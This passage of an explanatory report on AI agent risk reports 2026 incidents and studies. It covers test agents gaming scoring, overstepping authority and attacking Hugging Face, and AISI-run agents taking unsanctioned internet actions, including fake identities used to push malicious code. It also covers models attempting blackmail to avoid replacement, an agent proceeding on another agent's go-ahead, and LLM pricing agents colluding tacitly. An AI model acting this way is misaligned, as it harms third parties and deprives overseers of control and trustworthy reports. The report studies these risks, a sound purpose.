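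The known harm to DSEwiki was modest, because few people used the site and the moderator mainly lost time. But an office that gives an agent read-only access to its records relies on the same kind of restriction that failed here.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the source of these counts and covers mainly 7 to 13 July. The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited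 amount of private data.

Many of the agents on the message board had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. According to OpenAI, a main cause was that agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make a false solution pass.

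The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but their logged reasoning indicated that they expected the scoring to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. Specification gaming therefore explains the cheating but not all of what followed. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded one of the models for probing systems beyond its task, which may have made similar behaviour more likely in the test. Because that training rewarded conduct OpenAI did not want, the case does not fit goal misgeneralisation cleanly either.

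Some agents described the attack as unauthorised in their reasoning and then withdrew. One agent paused for the same reason but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. The second agent had no authority to approve anything, but its message had the same effect as permission from a person.

Outsiders' knowledge of the incident is limited. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such investigators depend on the company for continued access.

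### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests what advanced models can do before their public release. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times in a simulated computer network, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

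| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond what it was authorised to do in about a fifth of its runs. That share is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not fully independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

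In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the cases caused harm, but says that several came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on a person being vigilant.

AISI had made such behaviour easier. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them which uses of the internet were off limits. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the faulty prompt is only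 part of the explanation.

AISI cannot yet say when, or whether, the agents' reasoning treated the people they contacted as real rather than as part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) describes another test in which a similar confusion clearly mattered. The security firm Irregular told models to attack a fictional target and said they had no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake they did have access, and the target's invented name was also the address of a real website, which a model then attacked. The model followed its instructions, and the testers had unintentionally directed it at someone else's property.

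### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

The wiki posts and the AISI incident surprised the people running the agents. Anthropic had earlier tried to provoke harmful conduct in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them send emails without approval. In the best-known scenario, the model reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that day. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both attempted blackmail in 96% of runs.

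Critics object that the scenario was contrived. The experimenters put the compromising information directly in front of the model, left it few other ways to prevent its replacement and set a deadline of a few hours. A model trained on much fiction may merely continue such a story in the expected way. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said it had seen no evidence of this behaviour in real deployments. The 96% figure measures how models respond to one carefully built situation, so an office cannot use it to estimate its own risk.

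Anthropic also examined whether the model's reasoning treated the situation as a test. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55% of runs in which its output described the scenario as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model attempted blackmail only because the scenario was obviously an exercise. It isn't conclusive, since a model's statements may not reflect what drives its output.

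The events of 2026 answer part of the objection. Nobody put DSEwiki there to tempt the agents, and AISI was measuring technical skill, not honesty. Agents can evidently go beyond their authority even when no experimenter has arranged the opportunity. But these events also took place under unusual conditions.

### From tests to ordinary use

Safeguards are one clear difference between these tests and ordinary deployments. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems in the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service. By late August, after the attack, OpenAI had a monitoring system in place that it says would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running during the test.

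These are the company's own figures for one type of test, and "more than a hundredfold" is the best result, not a typical one. Even a low rate can produce many incidents if an organisation uses agents on a large scale. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in one test run in ten, and safeguards cut that to one in a thousand. An office that gives it 20,000 cases a year could still expect about 20 incidents.

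The tasks also differ. A benefits office does not ask its agent to break into a computer network, and most of its cases have a permitted solution. But some ordinary instructions are impossible to carry out. A hospital may tell an agent to bring every patient's wait below 90 days when it has too few surgeons, and give it no way to report that the target cannot be met. OpenAI now says it is training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. The agents in the wiki case also appear to have been looking up facts on the web under a time limit, which is much closer to office work than a hacking test is. Olejnik told Seetharaman and Satter that the findings suggest such behaviour may not be limited to cybersecurity tests.

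An ordinary deployment can be safer or more dangerous than a test, depending on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only draft letters has little opportunity to do harm, while one with full access to a computer can do damage without bypassing any restriction. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 case in which a user gave an agent access to his computer and the agent made changes that left it unusable. The agent had technical permission to make those changes, but they went beyond what the user wanted.

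None of the incidents described here is a confirmed case of an agent exceeding its authority while doing ordinary work for a European organisation. DSEwiki is a German-language site, but OpenAI was training or testing the agents that posted on it. AISI's agents were in a British test, and AISI says there is "no clear indication" of similar activity outside testing.

An agent's unauthorised activity can go unnoticed for a long time. The posts on DSEwiki were public for about three months before the researchers found them, and the researchers found them only because they went looking. An agent in a town hall or a hospital leaves traces in private records. If the organisation does not log what the agent does, or nobody reads the logs, it may never learn that the agent went beyond its instructions.

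## How one model's error repeats across many organisations

When one town's agent makes a mistake, the harm is usually limited to the people that town serves. If hundreds of towns use the same model and it makes the same mistake in all of them, the harm is much greater. Unlike a cascading failure, this doesn't require the error to spread from one town's system to another.

Suppose 200 municipalities each write their own instructions for a housing-benefit agent, and none of the instructions mention holiday pay. Each agent then has to decide how to treat it, and agents built on the same model are likely to decide the same way. If they get it wrong, each municipality sees only a few complaints and has no reason to suspect that the others have the same problem.

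A provider can also change the model for all these towns at once. If the old version left holiday pay out of income and the new one counts it, an agent that passed a town's tests in January may start underpaying people in March. The town's instructions and tools have not changed, so its staff may not know where to look for the cause. Some providers let a deployer stay on a particular version, but usually only until they retire it.

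Researchers call this dependence on shared models algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. The adoption figures from Eurostat and the national statistics offices count the firms that use AI but do not show how many firms in Europe share a model.

### Why the average hides the danger

Suppose *N* organisations each handle one case of the same kind, and each fails with probability *p*. The expected number of failures is *Np*, whether or not the failures tend to coincide. The variation around that average depends on *r*, the correlation between any two organisations' failures, where *r* is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the organisations always fail together.

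Each organisation contributes a variance of *p*(1−*p*), and each of the *N*(*N*−1) ordered pairs of organisations adds a covariance of *rp*(1−*p*). The variance of the total is therefore:

*Np*(1−*p*)[1 + (*N*−1)*r*]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average. For 1,000 organisations that each fail 1% of the time, the formula gives these results:

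| Correlation *r* | Chance that a second organisation fails if the first has | Average failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 99.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between failures at 1,000 organisations makes the standard deviation of the number of failures ten times as large as it would be if they were independent. This correlation could arise if one kind of application in eleven caused failures at about 110 of the organisations and the other ten kinds caused none. An ombudsman's office with enough staff for 40 complaints at a time would almost never run short if failures were independent, but in this example one kind of application in eleven would overwhelm the office.

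No organisation can tell from its own records whether its failures are correlated with those of others, because its error rate is 1% in both cases. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the total number of failures shrinks relative to the average as the number of organisations grows, but at a correlation of 0.1 it never falls below about three times the average.

### How similar different models' mistakes are

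Buying from different AI companies would help towns avoid this only if the companies' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do so, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

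In the larger collection of models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller one, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

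These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, whereas *r* measures whether they fail on the same cases. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than if they guessed at random.

In a third test, closer to office work, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, then compared a sample of these ratings with ratings they had made themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an eccentric one makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

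Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so high agreement alone reveals little. Their measure, CAPA, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that would be possible:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

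If those two models agreed on 90% of ten-option questions, CAPA would be (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Across more than 100 models with publicly available weights, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models had higher average CAPA scores with other developers' models of similar ability.

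This also weakens the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a model from another company 67% correct, although the other company's model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

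Newer studies mostly report similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14% of questions.

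*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Kim and colleagues did find that sharing a company had an effect, so the studies disagree about how much the provider matters, but both indicate that capable models tend to fail alike. A town that switches to another leading provider may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

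How much monoculture a study finds also depends on its baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that researchers must first decide what independence would look like and which models and questions to compare. If some questions are hard, many models will get them wrong without sharing a particular flaw. This makes little difference to someone with an unusual payslip, because a case that is hard for every model also goes wrong everywhere. But it affects the remedy, because switching models will not fix a case that is hard for all of them.

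All these results come from tests and simulations. They make it plausible that one model's error repeats across European organisations, but they do not measure how often this happens.

### When every organisation refuses the same person

A person wrongly refused by one bank can usually try another. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies cases where this doesn't help because every decision-maker fails the same person. It calls this "systemic failure" and compares how often it happens with how often it would happen by chance.

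Suppose three lenders each refuse 20% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, all three would refuse the same applicant in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three refuse 8%, the measure is 10, because applicants are refused everywhere ten times as often as they would be if the decisions were independent. Each lender still refuses 20% of applicants, so none of them would notice the overlap.

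To test whether shared components lead models to fail the same people, Bommasani and colleagues trained simple prediction models on data that included 1,000 German credit contracts and US census records. The models in some sets learned from the same records, while those in other sets learned from different records from the same source. Sharing records generally led the models to fail the same people more often, though not in every comparison. The average error rates were almost identical, so a check of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. In the census data, the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for bias against groups can miss people whom every model fails.

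Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In a test with photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared one. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the shared model's much broader training data kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the photo collection. Organisations that share a base model therefore may not fail the same people, and how each one adapts the model can matter.

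Kim and colleagues simulated firms using current language models to hire for the same kind of job. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20%. If all the firms had used one model with a fixed ranking, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so these figures do not measure how many rejections were unfair.

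*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts a case from before generative AI that suggests how an applicant might experience a repeated error. One employer after another rejected Kyle Behm, whose story the writer Cathy O'Neil made widely known. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

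Housing benefit is different because an applicant normally has only one municipality to apply to. The greater danger there is that thousands of people in different towns each receive the same refusal, rather than one person receiving it repeatedly.

### A small gender gap, repeated

A shared model can repeat a bias just as it can repeat any other error. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested AI models used for financial decision-making and found a gap of around 4% in favour of men. The European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?* describes this as similar to what other studies found in models that banks use to assess risk. The Commission's summary does not specify whether the gap is in approvals, amounts or scores.

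Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 56% of equally qualified women. If three banks approved applicants at these rates but decided independently, 6.4% of men and 8.5% of women would be refused by all three, a gap of about two percentage points. If the three banks used the same model and it gave each applicant the same answer every time, 40% of men and 44% of women would be refused by all three. The gap would remain four points however many banks using that model they tried.

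One bank might not be able to detect such a gap. With 500 male and 500 female applicants, chance alone could easily produce a difference of three or four percentage points. Ten banks that used the same model and pooled their figures would be much more likely to notice it. But they would have to know that they shared a model and be willing to compare results.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

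The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a useful precedent because the tax authority, which pays the benefit, applied the same methods to families across the country. The case involved only that authority, and no generative AI. Mostly during the 2010s, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money back from them. Many ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

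From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The model influenced which parents came under suspicion but did not set the amount they had to repay.

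The size of the debts resulted from the law and how officials and judges interpreted it. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not document €300 of the costs, the authority could reclaim the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Officials also investigated entire childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them, with no evidence against each family and no need for a risk score.

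The algorithm was only partly to blame for the scandal. It chose whom to check in a biased way, and the repayment rule then ruined families financially. A fairer model would have spared some parents an unjustified check, but the rule would still have ruined others whom officials selected by hand. A milder rule would have made the debts much smaller, though the scores would still have been discriminatory.

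Several hundred municipalities that share a model could come to resemble that one authority, even though each of them makes its own decisions.

### Whether a shared model is still the better choice

The main argument for sharing a model is that a good one makes fewer mistakes. If 1,000 organisations share a model that fails 1% of the time instead of using separate systems that fail 2% of the time, the expected number of failures falls from 20 to 10. For many services, that reduction could justify the risk of many organisations occasionally failing at once.

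Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a more accurate shared algorithm can make the average result worse. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The second firm hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

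If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would give an independent opinion and might find a strong candidate whom the algorithm underrated. If the algorithm is accurate enough, its accuracy outweighs this advantage, and each firm does better by using it, whatever its rival does. But a firm with a better ranking also takes the best candidate before its rival can more often. When both firms switch to the algorithm, each can lose more from facing a stronger rival than it gains from the better ranking.

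Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, there is always a level of accuracy at which two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates both choose the same algorithm, even though both would be better off if neither did. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. The result depends on the firms competing for candidates, so it does not carry over to housing benefit, where a correct award to one family takes nothing from another.

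Raghavan later co-wrote, with Hedden, the most detailed defence of monoculture. They argue that losses of this kind are usually modest, because a firm can profit by seeking out information that its rivals lack. They cite a result that the total value of the people hired is always at least half of the best possible, and is often much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms did worst among the language-model options when they all used the same model. They did best when they used the latest models from different companies, because accuracy mattered more than variety, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection.

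Hedden and Raghavan also reject the idea that monoculture shuts more people out. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. This is convincing when the number of jobs is fixed, but they acknowledge that if everyone above a set score succeeds, more people succeed when the algorithms differ. Loans and benefits are closer to this case, since a bank or a town does not have a fixed number of approvals to give.

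Hedden and Raghavan also propose combining many algorithms into one. In their simulations, firms hired better candidates when they shared a system that averaged all their separate estimates than when they used either a single algorithm or separate ones. But the simulations assumed that each firm's errors were independent, and language models' errors are not. The 15-model vote on Colombian law did worse than the best single model for this reason. Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that combining algorithms is always practical.

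They think a lack of exploration may be the strongest objection to monoculture. If a shared hiring platform wrongly ranks someone low, recruiters never see that person and the platform gets no evidence of its mistake. The person is more likely to get a chance somewhere if organisations use separate systems. In their simulations, several groups that learned separately were better at finding the best option than one group that shared all its information.

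Errors in a shared model can be easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect when the results come from one algorithm instead of many. If the provider fixes the treatment of holiday pay, 200 towns can stop underpaying people at once, whereas 200 separate systems would each need their own repair. A faulty fix would also reach every town, so it makes sense to try it in a few first. Fixing the model does not correct past decisions, which each town would have to find and recalculate.

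A fault must be discovered before it can be fixed, and a shared model can make discovery harder. If neighbouring towns use different systems, two sisters with identical payslips may receive different awards and ask why. If the towns share a model, both sisters receive the same wrong amount, which makes it look right. As a single organisation, the Dutch tax authority could have changed its approach for everyone at once, yet the injustice continued for years. Towns that share a model could keep some basis for comparison by having caseworkers decide a random sample of applications without seeing the agent's result.

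## How interacting systems and linked services spread harm

Towns that use the same model can all underpay people even if their systems never exchange messages. Other harms arise only because systems affect one another. In those cases, each system may work exactly as its owner intended, so testing it alone would find nothing wrong.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among interacting AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, their goals differ and they miss an outcome that would have been better for them. In collusion, they cooperate where people want them to compete, as sellers in a market should.

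### Two agents that solve the same problem

A hypothetical hospital uses one agent to manage beds and another to schedule operations, and tells both to avoid cancellations. The ward is one bed short on Monday and has one spare on Tuesday. The bed agent moves a patient's operation to Tuesday. Before the shared calendar shows the change, the scheduling agent moves a different patient to Tuesday. Either move alone would have solved the problem, but together they leave a bed empty on Monday and the ward one short on Tuesday. If both agents respond to the new shortage the same way, they may shift it to Wednesday.

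Hammond and colleagues produced a similar failure in simulated traffic. They trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, and GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so these figures don't predict what would happen on real roads. They do show that combining two rules can be dangerous even if each is safe when everyone follows it.

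The hospital could avoid its problem by having one agent announce each change and the other wait for the announcement. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating, except where agents must act in a split second or cannot exchange messages. They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, which could get worse as models improve, because in those cases the agents' own goals work against the result people want.

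### When each agent takes a little too much

Agents can conflict in this sense without being hostile. Suppose a clinic offers 100 appointments and 60 patients use agents to book them. To be safe, each agent reserves three slots and plans to cancel two at the last minute. The first 33 agents take 99 slots and serve their own patients well, but 26 of the other 27 patients get nothing, and 66 slots later go unused.

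*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models can avoid this kind of result. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit.

Each of the five agents can take ten tons a month, because the 50 tons they leave will grow back to 100. If one agent takes 15, only 45 tons remain, and the stock recovers to 90. The group can then take only 45 tons a month without shrinking the stock further. That agent gains five tons once, but the group loses five tons every month until somebody takes less. If all five agents take 15, the lake holds only 50 tons the following month, which is too little for each of them to take 15 again.

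Piatti and colleagues also tested the models on a shared pasture and a polluted river, running each model five times in each of the three settings. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did so. The researchers attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of what they took. Telling the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount helped considerably, and letting them talk reduced overuse by 21%. When the researchers added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33%.

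Newer models do better in a comparable test, at least when there is plenty to share. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and smaller versions of GPT-5.4. Each agent needs seven units of fish a month and drops out if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. Under standard conditions, the fishery lasted 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, but it lasted with no agent starving in only 52.5% of runs. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, the fishery lasted in only 20% of runs. The rules differ from Piatti and colleagues', so the percentages do not measure exactly how much models have improved.

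Rehm also let agents write binding rules, such as catch limits, and vote on them. Under standard conditions, this raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Rules made little difference when fish were scarce. A shared reserve of 100 units helped more in the harshest version, raising the share from 2.5% to 27.5%.

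Better reasoning does not guarantee cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents could pay to punish others who contributed nothing to a common fund. Models built for step-by-step reasoning punished less and contributed less, which left both them and the group worse off.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) points out that all five agents in the original GovSim run on the same model. Agents from different companies, acting for patients who have never met, might cooperate more or less than these did. The simulated agents also know the rules of the lake they share, whereas a booking agent may be unable to tell how many slots other agents are holding.

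### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best real-world evidence that interacting software can weaken competition comes from German petrol stations, and it does not involve generative AI. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used frequent price records from stations across the country to study how margins changed after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

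The records did not identify the stations that used the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. Comparing the stations that changed with the rest would still be misleading, because a station might adopt the software in response to changes in its local market. The researchers therefore used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it. A headquarters decides for many stations at once, so its choice should depend less on conditions at any one of them.

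Margins rose at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but not at adopting stations without any. If the software had only cut costs or predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

An earlier working paper by Assad and co-authors found that adoption raised margins by 9% where stations had competitors. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. The margin is a small part of the pump price, so if a station earned 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about 2 cents.

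The pattern fits software that has learned to avoid undercutting its rivals, but the researchers could not examine the programs and inferred which stations had adopted them. The data contain no evidence that stations or software suppliers agreed to raise prices.

### Language models that set prices

Earlier pricing programs often needed long training in a particular market before they reached high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether a general language model would set high prices without that training. They had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, but they could not exchange messages. The instructions made long-term profit the top priority and did not mention collusion.

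In this simulated market, each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm kept choosing its most profitable price given the other's current price, both would end up charging 1.47 and earning about 22 per period. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 per period from each.

If both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66, its profit under Fish and colleagues' demand formula rises by 7 to about 41 for that period, while its rival's falls to about 20. If the rival retaliates and both prices drop to 1.47, each firm earns 22 per period from then on, almost 12 less than before the price cut. Two agents that treat retaliation as likely can therefore keep their prices high without any agreement.

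GPT-4 agents ended up with prices well above 1.47, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, which led to higher prices and to profits close to those of a single owner. The other stated that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales, but the average price was still about 1.69. A manager could write either version and reasonably believe they were only asking for good business sense.

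Fish and colleagues also tested whether concern about price wars helped cause the high prices. In each period, agents wrote plans for the next. The researchers reset runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set a price. The resulting prices were substantially higher. Because only the agent's plans had changed, this is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between what agents wrote and what they charged.

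Telling agents to value early profit more than later profit did not work as a remedy, even though a firm that cares less about the future has less to fear from retaliation. The average price was almost the same as with the second version of the instructions, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using the version of the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the single owner's, though the median was lower, at 1.72. The average profit was a little under halfway from the competitive level to the single owner's. The tendency towards high prices had persisted through two more years of AI development, and a follow-up paper by the same researchers also found it, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic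 and Google.

The main experiment used a simple market with two firms and no new competitors. The results held when demand for the firms' products differed or the firms used different instructions. But *AI and collusion* (2026), a review by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cites research by Keppo and colleagues suggesting that more agents, and more varied ones, make collusion less likely. The CMA sees no overall consensus among researchers. Real companies have begun to use the technology. Fish and colleagues name Virgin Atlantic as one of several airlines with generative AI pricing tools, though this does not show that the tools have raised any fares.

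### What competition law can reach

The CMA describes four ways in which algorithms can contribute to collusion. Competitors may agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 UK case. Competitors may also share confidential information through a common software supplier, or each use software that reacts predictably to each other's prices. Finally, advanced AI systems may learn to coordinate without anyone intending it.

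Software that learns to keep prices high, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, is much harder for the law to deal with than managers who deliberately agree on prices. The UK prohibition on anti-competitive agreements covers only agreements or coordinated practices between businesses. The CMA can also open a market investigation, which may lead to remedies without proof that the firms had reached an understanding. It can therefore act against high prices that nobody planned, but only after customers have started to pay them.

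The CMA advises businesses to test how pricing systems respond to different wording and to consider explicit instructions against collusion. Fish and colleagues' results support such testing, but the instruction about early profit failed, which suggests that a firm should measure the effect of any wording before relying on it.

### Agents that buy for consumers

Agents may soon act for buyers as well as sellers. *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA's March 2026 assessment, describes a hypothetical service that watches a household's spending, looks for better energy and broadband deals, and switches providers within limits the customer has set. Such an agent could help people who lack the time or confidence to shop around, and they might pay less.

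So far, most businesses allow agents to act only within narrow limits. The CMA reports that shopping agents typically search, compare and start simple actions with the user's confirmation, and that staff often take over difficult cases. It is therefore mainly concerned about what could happen as agents gain more authority. An agent might switch a household to an unsuitable contract by mistake, or steer it towards products that earn the provider more. Customers may also find it hard to leave a provider that holds their preferences and history.

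The CMA warns of "agentic collusion" if many businesses let autonomous agents set prices in response to one another. Agents that shop for consumers could add another form of collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that independently learn to exploit the same biases in these agents. For example, if an agent tends to choose the first product on a page, the platform may learn to charge more for that position, and the seller who gets it may learn to raise the product's price. The shopper pays for both increases, even though the platform and seller never agreed to them.

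For services like the one in its hypothetical example, the CMA recommends mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions, detailed logs and clear liability if an agent acts outside the customer's instructions. UK consumer law already applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the UK regulators for finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal agents. Confirmation helps with an unwanted purchase, but it does little when every offer in the market has become more expensive, because the customer has nothing to compare the price with.

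### How one failure leads to others

Failures can also cascade, with one causing another, between systems that take no account of one another. If the town's housing-benefit agent enters an income that is too high, a housing association may use that figure to raise the rent. The tenant falls behind, the association's software reports the arrears, and a bank's system refuses her a loan, even though each later system processes its input correctly.

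Let *R* be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure causes *R* more on average, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

The total is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and a cascade can continue until no systems are left to reach or somebody stops it.

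Averages hide how uneven cascades are. Suppose further failures occur independently and at random, following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The share of cascades that stop after one or two failures then changes much less than the average total:

| *R* | Average total number of failures | Cascades that stop after one or two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 61% |
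| 0.9 | 10 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 53% |

When *R* rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the average total per cascade quadruples, but more than half of all cascades still end almost at once. An organisation that sees mostly small incidents could easily miss the change.

*R*, the average number of new failures each failure causes, depends on how many systems rely on the one that failed and how likely each is to fail as a result. If 18 systems use a town's income records and each has a 5% chance of failing when a record is wrong, *R* is 0.9. A check that catches half of those failures in time would cut *R* to 0.45 and reduce the expected total number of failures, including the first, from 10 to fewer than 2.

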